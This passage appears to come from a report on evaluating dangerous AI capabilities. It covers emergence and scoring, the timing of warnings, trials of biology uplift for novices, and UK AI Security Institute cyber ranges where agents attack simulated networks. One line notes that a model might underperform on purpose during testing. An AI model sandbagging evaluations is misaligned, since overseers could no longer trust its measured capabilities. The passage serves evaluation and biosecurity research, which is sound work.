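When success per step rises from 0.80 to 0.90, the model makes half as many mistakes but still almost never completes the attack. A tester who runs the stronger model ten times and scores only completed attacks has a 71% chance of recording nothing but failures. Counting steps would reveal the improvement, because the average more than doubles. After two more similar improvements, the model succeeds about half the time. A tester who had counted steps would have seen the progress leading up to this, while the change would seem sudden to one who had scored only completed attacks.

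*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the general mechanism. An underlying score may rise smoothly with model size, but if the test reports only whether the score has passed a fixed mark, the result jumps from 0 to 1 when the score passes it.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the calculation round to find the longest task that a model can complete with a chosen probability s:

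H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

A model that gets 90% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 7 steps. At 98% the task can be 34 steps long, and at 99% it can be 69. The rise from 98% to 99% would look trivial on a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of the task the model can manage.

Real tasks differ from this simple model in several ways. To study one of them, Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of common words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, yet within 15 turns even the best had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors later. So a long task can be harder than success on single steps would suggest.

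Models that reason at length before answering did not have this weakness, and they could do far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when it had to answer directly, while R1, a version with reasoning, managed more than 100. Anyone extrapolating from V3's direct answers would have badly underestimated R1.

An agent that notices its mistakes can also do much better than the formula predicts. If an agent succeeds on 90% of first attempts and can retry each failed step once, its success rate per step rises to 99% and its chance of completing the attack rises from 3% to 72%. In a real attack, however, the first failure might alert the defenders, so the benefit of retrying depends on which mistakes an attacker could recover from.

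Counting steps gives much less warning when one step is far harder than the rest. In a 32-step attack, a model might succeed 99% of the time at each of 31 steps and 5% of the time at the remaining one. Its average success per step is 96%, but it completes the attack less than 4% of the time. If the next model reaches 90% on the hard step, the average rises by less than three percentage points, while the completion rate rises to 66%. Testers therefore need separate results for each step and expert advice about which steps are likely to stop an attacker.

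In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the choice of scoring explained reported jumps in ability. They rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic answers by counting how many pieces of each answer were wrong, instead of requiring the whole answer to be right, and found that performance rose more smoothly. In *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Schaeffer suggested that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable new abilities.

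That is too reassuring when the task is an attack. A 32-step attack may not harm its victim until the last step succeeds, so the completion rate is a fair measure of the danger, which really can rise quickly. Partial scores are useful because they may show that a rise is coming.

Other researchers doubt that scoring explains everything. Berti and colleagues point out that a model which gives 2724 as the sum of 4237 and 5487 gets only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. Partial credit can therefore make a useless answer look like progress. They also cite tasks, including French-to-English translation, where scores jumped even with partial credit.

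Berti and colleagues review experiments with conflicting results. Du and colleagues trained models of three sizes and saw abrupt improvements even when they measured how much probability the models gave to the right answer. Sun and Wang examined collections of 1,186 and 4,569 models on twelve benchmarks in all and found no sharp jump with size on any benchmark.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers a possible explanation for some of this disagreement. Training starts from random settings, and models of the same size can end up in two groups, one that has learned a task and one that mostly hasn't. The chance of learning the task rises gradually with model size. Someone who trains only one model of each size may therefore see either a steady climb or a sudden leap, depending on luck. According to Berti and colleagues, the researchers trained at least 200 small models at each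 size for some of these experiments, and the two groups still appeared in their language tests when scoring was continuous.

This result complicates tracking, because a developer can't afford to train a frontier model hundreds of times. The chance of a dangerous ability could be rising steadily while the few models that exist show no sign of it. For the same reason, nobody knows whether frontier models split into two groups like this.

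The dispute was still open in 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says researchers disagree about how unpredictable these leaps are, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) also treats their suddenness as contested.

Some attempts at forecasting look promising. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a single-author preprint, claims to predict when an ability will appear in a particular training run by watching for a precursor inside the model. An early snapshot of one openly published model already had the precursor but lacked the ability. Tracking needs this kind of sign, but the method covers only small models and abilities whose precursors researchers already understand.

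*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated how high models could score on six benchmarks for a given amount of training compute. The limits estimated from earlier models remained reliable for later ones on four of the six benchmarks, but the limit for mathematical reasoning kept rising.

On this evidence, the first premise is most reliable for long tasks that experts can divide into known steps and test separately. It is least reliable when progress depends on a new training method or on a single step no model can yet do.

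### How much time a warning gives

Lead time is the time between a test result that signals a danger and the moment the danger is real. One way to estimate it uses a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50%, for example, completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

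If the horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

Let H be the horizon at which the danger becomes real. The model reaches it after T months, where

T = d × log₂(H ÷ h₀)

Only part of that time is available for preparation. A model may reach h₀ just after one test, and nobody would notice until the next test, g months later. If the safeguards then take b months to build, the time to spare is T − g − b.

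These numbers are illustrative, not a forecast. Going from a 2-hour horizon to a 16-hour one takes three doublings, which is 24 months if the horizon doubles every eight months and 12 months if it doubles every four. Allowing three months between tests and nine months for preparation leaves 12 months to spare in the slow case and none in the fast one.

Sinha and colleagues showed that the horizon can keep doubling even as a model's success rate per step rises by smaller and smaller amounts. They cite a 2025 estimate from METR that the horizon for software tasks was doubling every seven months, but that rate may not hold.

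Measurement errors can use up the spare time. If the true horizon is k times the measured one, the danger arrives d × log₂(k) months earlier than expected. Testers who use a poor scaffold and measure only half of a model's true horizon lose one doubling, which is eight months in the slow case and four in the fast one. The fast case had no time to spare, so the danger would come four months before the safeguards were ready. A mistake about the horizon at which the danger begins has the same effect, and nobody has shown that it begins at 16 hours or at any other horizon.

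The choice of success rate matters too, because an attacker who can try many times may accept a 10% chance. Under the simple model of independent steps, the horizon at 10% is 3.3 times the horizon at 50%. If attackers could do serious damage with 16-hour tasks at that lower rate, the danger would arrive about seven months sooner in the fast case.

The formula also gives the level at which to set the alarm. With three months between tests and nine months of preparation, the alarm has to go off at a horizon of 5.7 hours if the horizon doubles every eight months, and at 2 hours if it doubles every four. A developer that set the level while progress was slow would have to lower it once progress sped up.

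### How often to test

A test is useful only if its result arrives before the last moment to start building safeguards. At today's horizon, that moment is T − b months away. One cautious rule would be to test again when half of that time has passed. In the slow case, 15 months remain, so the next test is due after seven and a half months and the one after that less than four months later. In the fast case, only three months remain, so the next test is due after six weeks.

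Each interval between tests is half as long as the one before, and testers would recalculate if the horizon began to grow faster. Once the horizon reaches about 7.3 hours in the slow case, or 3.4 hours in the fast one, the developer has to start on the safeguards regardless of what the next test might find. Testing more often after that point cannot make up for a late start.

Hillebrandt (2023), in *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests*, made a similar proposal for the training of a single model. He measured progress by computing used, because developers can record this exactly, and wanted tests to become exponentially more frequent after 10^22 arithmetic operations. A developer that had changed its data or algorithms would pause far earlier, at perhaps 10^19 operations, to check whether the model was already surprisingly good. Training would stop automatically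 if a test showed a sudden jump in capability. Because all-or-nothing scoring could create false jumps, Hillebrandt recommended giving credit for correct steps.

Testing more often as a model approaches the frontier is sound, but Hillebrandt's fixed ceiling of 10^26 operations is harder to defend. By his own estimate, better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result every nine months. After three years, a developer could therefore reach the same result with a sixteenth of the computing, well below the ceiling.

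The Frontier Model Forum cautions that a benchmark run during training may reveal little about an early-stage model that has not been fine-tuned. Its guidance bases the timing of tests on the risk and on how large an improvement the developer expects, rather than on a fixed interval. Developers can leave some tests until close to release if the danger comes from attackers with few resources, who would need public access to the model. They need to test earlier for skills that would help a sophisticated adversary, who might steal the model before its release, and for autonomous abilities, because a model could take unexpected actions while still inside the company.

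The Forum suggests running cheap benchmarks throughout training and starting a fuller assessment if the scores jump. An unexpectedly low score also deserves a closer look, because the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose. Giving partial credit on difficult tasks can show progress earlier. Testing whether a model can overcome the main obstacles to an attack takes a few days to a couple of weeks, so testers could hardly repeat these tests every few days. Like Vaccaro and colleagues, the Forum suggests saving trials with human participants for occasional checks.

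A sensible schedule would set a maximum interval between tests and add a new test whenever a much better model, scaffold or prompting method appears.

### The missing fire alarm

Even with a good schedule, people may not agree on which results are alarming. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, predicted that there would be no point before general AI arrived when everyone agreed it was close. He based the fire alarm comparison on a 1968 experiment in which John Darley and Bibb Latané let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke.

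Yudkowsky argues that people in a group hold back because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door, since most alarms are false. But everyone hears the alarm and knows the others have heard it too, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

He thought people would always be able to dispute signs of general AI. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned partly that computers had improved and partly that chess required less general intelligence than they had assumed. Critics can explain away any later milestone the same way. He also didn't trust experts to notice that a breakthrough was close. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew.

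Yudkowsky once asked a panel of prominent AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered examples. One was a score of 80% or more on a particular language test, on which the best systems then scored between 50% and 60%. Within months, a new result reached about 70%.

Readers of the essay suggested ways to create an alarm. One proposed asking researchers in advance what would alarm them, and another added that researchers should say how much warning those signs would give. A third observed that people respond to fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood, so even a somewhat arbitrary signal might work if people had rehearsed how to respond. Constantin accepted the point about fire alarms but thought Yudkowsky gave too little weight to the absence of evidence that general AI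 was close, because seeing no signs of a powerful system is at least weak evidence that none exists.

Misuse tests have an advantage here because they concern particular harms. People can agree beforehand on how to tell whether an agent has got through a simulated network from one end to the other, even if they never agree on what counts as general AI. Shevlane and colleagues wanted some tests to be understandable to people without technical training, so that the results would create common knowledge of the risk. A capability threshold, a level of ability at which a developer or government has said it will act, is meant to settle in advance what counts as a warning.

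Mowshowitz suggested an agent's ability to earn money by itself as one possible alarm, and challenged anyone who disagreed to name a better one. But he predicted that testers would find abilities that everyone had previously said should prevent a model's release, and that the developer would add some safeguards, change the criteria and release it anyway. An alarm is of little use if the people it is meant to warn can redefine it afterwards, so the third premise depends on how developers and governments have responded to test results.

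Some dangers may give no useful signal. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay compared progress to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is twenty rolls at the start and still twenty just before the 1 comes up. If a dangerous ability depends on a breakthrough of that kind, tests will not show that it is getting closer. Yudkowsky concluded that people should not wait for a signal before starting work. For misuse, this means beginning the slowest preparations early and using the tests to decide when to speed them up.

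## How much a model helps an attacker: trials in biology

In biology, models outscored experts on written tests before anyone had properly measured how much they would help a person in a laboratory. On the UK AI Security Institute's questions about experiments that have gone wrong, experts scored 44% and the best models of 2025 scored almost 1.9 times as high. The 322 virology questions mentioned earlier make up the Virology Capabilities Test (2025), from the non-profit SecureBio. About three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the parts they took, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61%, as Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reported in May 2026.

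Those scores don't measure how much harm a person could do with the models' help. An attacker would have to make a workable plan, get materials and equipment, do the laboratory work, and use the result without being caught. Failure at any stage ruins the attempt, and a written test covers little beyond planning.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a novice has a 20% chance of making a good plan, 50% of getting the materials, 5% of succeeding in the laboratory and 50% of managing the rest. The chance of succeeding at all four is 0.25%. If a model raises the first figure to 80% and changes nothing else, that chance rises to 1%. Uplift is then 4 as a ratio but only 0.75 percentage points as a difference. If the laboratory work were harder, the ratio would stay the same but the difference would shrink towards zero. Estimating the danger therefore requires knowing how people do in the laboratory,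 with and without a model.

### Trials on paper

The early trials asked people only for plans and written answers. RAND, an American research institute, randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from summer 2023. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND found no significant difference in how workable the plans were (p = 0.64). If the models had made no difference, chance would still have produced a gap at least that large about 64% of the time.

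OpenAI also used written tasks in its early work, and treated a score of at least 8 out of 10 from an expert as a sign of increased concern. Righetti (2024) notes in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* that OpenAI's researchers admitted choosing that threshold fairly arbitrarily.

Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, ran a much larger trial on a model that Amazon had not yet released. The 527 participants, who had little or no relevant training, wrote plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and 139 of them worked on biology. One group had only the internet, and another had the model from the start. A third planned without the model on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

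An improvement counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, was at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. The biology plans did not, even though the experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 19% of the assisted biology cases.

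The trial used the Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence for each comparison as the number of comparisons grows, so it could miss a real effect. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this correction can hide real risks, and recommend publishing the uncorrected results beside the corrected ones.

Companies are still running small planning trials. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which novices had five hours to write a laboratory plan using either Beam, the company's new model, or Kimi K3, a rival model. Reflection concluded that neither gave material uplift, although it acknowledged a small sample and a significant outlier. That conclusion goes further than the comparison allows, because similar results with two models don't show how much either adds to an ordinary web search.

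### Novices on knowledge tests

People gain much more from models on tasks with a definite answer that they can find at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), researchers from the AI company Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tasks. Some participants could use several frontier models, while the comparison group had the internet without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

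Accuracy rose from about 5% without the models to over 17% with them, a ratio of about 3.5. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but their figure is a ratio of odds. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 5% success rate gives odds of 1 to 19.

The assisted novices did better than the comparison group on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On the Virology Capabilities Test they scored 28%, against 5% for novices without models and 22% for experts using the internet. They also beat the experts on two of the other three tests that had an expert score. These results don't show that assisted novices equal experts in general, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no access to models, and only ten novices took the written tests, each answering some questions with models and some without.

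The exception among the eight was a long design task in virology, on which novices with models scored 53% and those without scored 58%. The organisers had given every participant the paper with the key method. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of the models' advantage, because finding the right paper would otherwise have been a large part of the task.

Models working alone often did better than novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices with models scored 25%. On LAB-Bench, the figures were 61% and 42%. Novices with models most clearly outscored the models alone on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, but a few participants had found its questions posted in full online.

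The UK AI Security Institute reports a similar gain on a more practical task. It asked people without a scientific background to write a plan for a laboratory procedure, and those with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds (interval 2.8 to 7.9) of producing a feasible one. Depending on the starting rate, multiplying the odds by 4.7 would raise a success rate of 10% to 34%, or one of 50% to 82%.

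### The laboratory trial

Until 2026, published studies of people doing the physical work were rare and typically had ten participants or fewer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a trial with 153 participants. The non-profit Active Site ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, whose members make the models. The funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

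The participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before an independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to a group with models and 76 to a group with only the internet. Both groups had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The model group could use the internet and all the frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

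The organisers set five tasks that together stood in for the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from, and the researchers had registered their main measure of success before the trial began.

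The measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a stand-in virus. In the model group, 4 of 77 people did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The model group's rate was 1.4 percentage points lower, a ratio of 0.79. With so few successes, both figures are very uncertain, and the confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62.

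Almost everyone had expected more successes. Hong and colleagues based the trial's size on the assumption in the first row below, and in a companion study, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted the result.

| Completed all three core tasks | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
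| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Because the success rate was low, the trial could not reliably detect moderate effects. The researchers calculated that if the models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If the models had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%. The main result is therefore poor evidence that models don't help, though it does count against the large jump the forecasters expected.

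On other measures, the models appeared to help more. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the model group and 55% of the internet group succeeded, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 80% and 63%, a statistically significant difference. The model group also finished the task about six days sooner on average.

Hong and colleagues then divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each. The model group was ahead on 21 of them. The exception was the final step of assembling DNA, which everyone had to pass to complete the core sequence. As with the 32-step attack, counting steps revealed a difference that the completion rate did not show.

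### What an estimate of 1.4 means

To get more out of the data, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimated that a language model would make a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% chance that the true ratio lies in that range. (The upper end happens to match that of the interval for the raw result.)

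For a task that 5% of novices can do unaided, the estimated success rate with a model ranges from 3.7% to 13%, so the models could have reduced success by a quarter, made no difference or more than doubled it. The estimated chance that they helped at all was about 86%. The trial therefore doesn't prove that models are useless in a laboratory. It doesn't establish a 40% improvement either, particularly as the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

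The interval does make a very large effect unlikely. The fivefold increase that Vaccaro and colleagues gave as an example of a worrying effect is well outside it. But a twofold increase is well inside it, and some people would consider that far too much for a sufficiently deadly weapon.

The estimate of 1.4 also applies to one task at a time. For the core sequence, the same analysis estimated a ratio of only 1.3, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying 1.4 by itself for three tasks in a row would give a ratio of almost three, but this assumes that the models help equally with every task and that success at one task is independent of success at the next. In the trial, help with growing cells was of limited use to someone who then got stuck on the DNA.

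Even the upper end of the interval is not a worst case. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as one, because they tested novices with ordinary chat access to mid-2025 models. The same models might give more help to a more skilled user, or to someone using specialised biology software built on top of them. In other respects, participants had an easier task than an attacker would, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and didn't require anyone to join the steps into one continuous project.

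### Why written tests and laboratory work disagree

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two main studies and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. The difference is probably not due to chance. If baseline accuracy is 5%, the interval in the knowledge study corresponds to a ratio of success rates between about 2.4 and 5.3. The interval for a typical laboratory task has an upper limit of 2.62, so the two barely overlap. The studies used many of the same models, but different people and very different tasks.

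The reason for the gap affects how long the laboratory result will stay relevant. If novices failed because they lacked manual skill, a model that knows more biology may not help them much. If they failed because the models gave bad advice, better models could change the result quickly.

The traditional explanation is hands-on skill, which biologists call tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire by practice and find hard to put into words. Seeing healthy cells helps a beginner more than reading a description of them. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that they needed to watch somebody do the work.

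But the trial also gave a reason to doubt this explanation. Growing cells was supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the internet group taught themselves to do it. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defence. They write for SecureBio and draw on about 60 years of laboratory work, counting their colleagues' experience as well as their own. The success with cells partly supports their argument, although very few people in either group completed the whole sequence.

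Laboratory robots might also make up for some of an attacker's lack of hands-on skill. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on biology tasks done with software, and leading models match or exceed experts on them. In a follow-up experiment, a model wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot, which assembled DNA. An attacker would still need access to such a robot.

The evidence that the models gave bad advice is stronger, at least for the DNA task. They often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Participants who used the models first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by SecureBio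 and RAND, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and also found frequent errors. It concludes that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

A novice would have trouble spotting such errors. Experts write most of the questions in the written tests, using the correct terms and including the relevant facts. A novice may not know which facts are relevant or what to ask next. Laboratory results are also messier than exam questions. Existing tests rely on images selected for scientific papers and may miss the ambiguity of real results, so OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks in November 2026 that use raw data from routine experiments.

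The participants may also not have known how to use the models well. In the laboratory trial, 40% of those with models never uploaded a photograph, even though some problems would have been much easier to show than to describe. The knowledge study also suggests this, since models alone often beat the people using them. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models scored higher.

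That strategy works only when the model is usually right. On the DNA task, participants who deferred to it could have confidently ordered the wrong materials. Hong and colleagues also found that people who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells. The UK AI Security Institute, however, mentions internal studies in which novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Neither pattern is strong evidence about cause, because keen participants may both ask more questions and work harder, and participants who get stuck may ask more questions as a result.

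Bad advice and unskilled use of the models explain more of the gap than poor manual skill does. This is worrying because both could improve without anyone getting better at using a pipette. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice than those from mid-2025. But correct advice counts as uplift only if a beginner can carry it out, and the researchers could not test that by analyzing conversations.

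### A test hard enough to convince sceptics

People can see results like these and keep believing what they believed before. Righetti, later a senior author of the laboratory trial, described the problem in 2024 on *Planned Obsolescence*, a blog edited by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. He imagined the head of an AI company testing whether a new model is dangerous. The model passes a test of biology facts, but sceptics say that anybody could look them up. It passes a harder test that a search engine can't solve, and they reply that knowing about biology doesn't mean being able to do it in practice. It diagnoses failed experiments, and they point out that a beginner wouldn't know what to ask.

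Even a laboratory trial in which a model helped people make a stand-in virus might not settle whether the model is dangerous. The stand-in may be easier to make than a dangerous virus, and a terrorist may have a garage instead of a professional laboratory and would still face other obstacles after making the virus. Righetti complains that a model that fails these tests is probably safe, but people can still dispute whether one that passes is dangerous. Companies then make the tests a little harder, and people have the same dispute about the new results.

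He proposed starting instead with a test so demanding that a pass would justify very costly precautions. Non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with AI mentors and half with only the internet. Each would get $50,000 and the use of a secure laboratory set up like a garage. They would have to find a method, buy the equipment and learn the skills themselves, perhaps over three months, with a large prize for success. A trusted team could take over any step too dangerous for volunteers.

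The great merit of this proposal is that it would make people agree beforehand on what would change their minds. They could still dispute the threshold, and Righetti himself asks whether a 5% success rate would be alarming enough or whether it should be 50%. When a test is this realistic, a finding that the model helps is also more trustworthy than a finding of no effect, because fewer people complete a harder task, with or without a model. A model could give real help at several stages even if nobody in either group finishes.

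If both groups did well, uplift would be small but the danger considerable. Restricting models would then do little good, and money would be better spent on other defences.

The 2025 trial had random assignment, physical work and eight weeks of practice, but it supplied the laboratory and split the project into separate tasks. Even so, only nine of its 153 participants completed the core sequence. A test without these simplifications would probably have even fewer successes, so it would need many more participants to show whether a model helped.

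By a rough calculation, a trial would need about 435 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the success rate from 5% without a model to 10% with one. With a budget of $50,000 per person, the two groups would need $43.5 million, plus the cost of staff, laboratories and prizes. If fewer than 5% succeeded without a model, detecting a doubling would take even more people.

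That is a lot for a research group but not for a government or a large AI company. In late 2026 the UK set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to make sure AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the government is providing £100 million and that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. A trial on Righetti's scale would fit within that budget, although the two companies would be helping to pay for tests of their own products.

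### Results for last year's models

Trials take time, even when they are well funded, and models change in the meantime. Participants in the laboratory trial started work on 26 June 2025 and finished on 22 August, and the results were published on 18 February 2026. GPT-5 arrived during the trial, on 7 August, and Claude Opus 4.1 followed on 18 August, so participants had Opus 4.1 for only the last week. When the results were published, the models used for most of the work were at least eight months old.

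A delay of eight months would use up most of the preparation time in the earlier illustrations. If the relevant ability doubled every four months, it would quadruple between the start of the trial and the release of its results. Nobody has measured a doubling time for help with laboratory work, and it may well be longer than for software. But the delay is a serious problem at any plausible speed, because a trial can take longer than the time between frontier models.

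Organisers could shorten the delay by publishing early results and keeping a laboratory, a pool of volunteers and an approved plan ready for the next model. They can't do much about the weeks people need to learn and experiments need to run. Cutting that time would make the test easier to finish on time but less realistic.

Between trials, researchers could put the questions that participants asked in the 2025 trial to each new model and have experts grade the replies. Work by Rodriguez and colleagues suggests that this would show whether the worst advice has improved, at a small fraction of the cost of a trial. It would not show whether beginners ask better questions after getting a better first answer, or whether they manage to act on the replies.

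By November 2026, apparently nobody had published a completed laboratory trial of models released that year. Reflection said in its November report that its laboratory trials for more capable models were at an early stage. The best direct evidence of what a novice can do in a laboratory with an AI model's help therefore still came from the summer of 2025.

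## One capability followed over time: attacks on simulated networks

An agent can carry out a whole cyber test on a computer, without a laboratory or volunteers. Testers can therefore give the same test to one model after another, which nobody has yet done with laboratory trials in biology. The UK AI Security Institute has tracked cyber capability in this way since 2023. It began by questioning chatbots, moved on to short challenges, and then built simulated networks, which it made harder as the models improved.

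### Short challenges

The short challenges are mostly capture-the-flag exercises, which the AI Security Institute sorts by the experience a person would need. For comparisons over time, the Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses a fixed set of 70 tasks. Eighteen suit technical people who know little about security, 25 suit apprentices with one to three years' experience, 19 suit practitioners with three to ten years, and 8 suit experts with more than ten.

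The best models of early 2024 succeeded at apprentice-level tasks just over 10% of the time. By 2025 the figure was 50%, according to the UK AI Security Institute's trends report. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level tasks 73% of the time, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

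The Institute limits how many tokens (words or parts of words) a model can process in each attempt. In the Mythos evaluation, agents had up to 50 million tokens for each practitioner or expert task but only 2.5 million for each easier one. Directly comparing the apprentice and expert scores would therefore be misleading.

### Fitting a time horizon

Years of experience are a crude measure of difficulty, so the Institute also converts its results into a time horizon, using a method from METR. It first needs a human time for every task. The Institute timed security experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs a model on all the tasks and fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. A simple curve of this kind is

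P(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a human expert needs, P(t) is the model's chance of success, h is the task length at which that chance is 50%, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 60 minutes and b is 1. The model would succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its time horizon would be an hour at 50% success but only 15 minutes at 80%, so two reports on the same model can give different figures if they use different success rates.

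The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, a horizon of 16 minutes at the 80% level. This applies to tasks like the Institute's own, with a simple scaffold and the limit of 2.5 million tokens. Both restrictions make the figure understate what the model can do. The Institute keeps them to compare models fairly and because the method stops working when models succeed too often.

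Fitting the curve requires some failures. If a model completes even the longest tasks every time, the results don't show where success starts to fall, and any sufficiently large value of h fits them equally well. The longest task in the set takes an expert about 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with the token limit. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and completed the sixth every time once the Institute removed the limit. By spring 2026, the Institute could tell that these models had long horizons but not how long those horizons were.

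Even below that ceiling, a task's length is an imperfect guide to its difficulty for models. Models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, and they easily complete others that people find hard. With only six long tasks, one or two unusual ones could move the estimate a lot.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

A cyber range tests whether an agent can combine these separate skills. The range called The Last Ones simulates a company network with about 20 machines. The agent starts with a foothold inside the network and has to complete 32 steps to reach a protected database and steal its data. The Institute estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. The scoring groups the steps into nine milestones, so the agent earns credit for progress even when it doesn't finish (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026).

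Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, completed 16 of the 32 steps on average but never finished. In April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and became the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Scores were still rising at that limit, so the AI Security Institute expected a higher limit to raise them further.

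If every step were equally hard, as in the simple example of a 32-step attack described earlier, a model that averaged 16 steps would finish about one run in five, and a model that averaged 22 would finish nearly half its runs. Both models finished fewer than that, which suggests that some of the later steps are much harder than the rest, although ten runs per model are too few to be sure. Counting steps revealed progress before anyone saw a completed attack, but it gave little warning, because Opus 4.6 got halfway only about two months before Mythos Preview finished.

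In May the Institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The improvement from 3 successes to 6 could easily be luck, since two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time.

The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a range that focuses on industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. The April version had got stuck in the ordinary computer network leading to those systems, so its failure showed little about whether it could attack them. The AI Security Institute concludes from the improvement that a later version of the same model can be more capable. Testing only new releases would have missed this.

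Both ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company network. They have no human defenders or defensive software, and the agent isn't penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. They also begin after the break-in, so they don't test how an attacker would gain access. The Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself. Even a 30% success rate is worrying for organisations with weak defences. The Institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against strong defences.

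### Zero Energy

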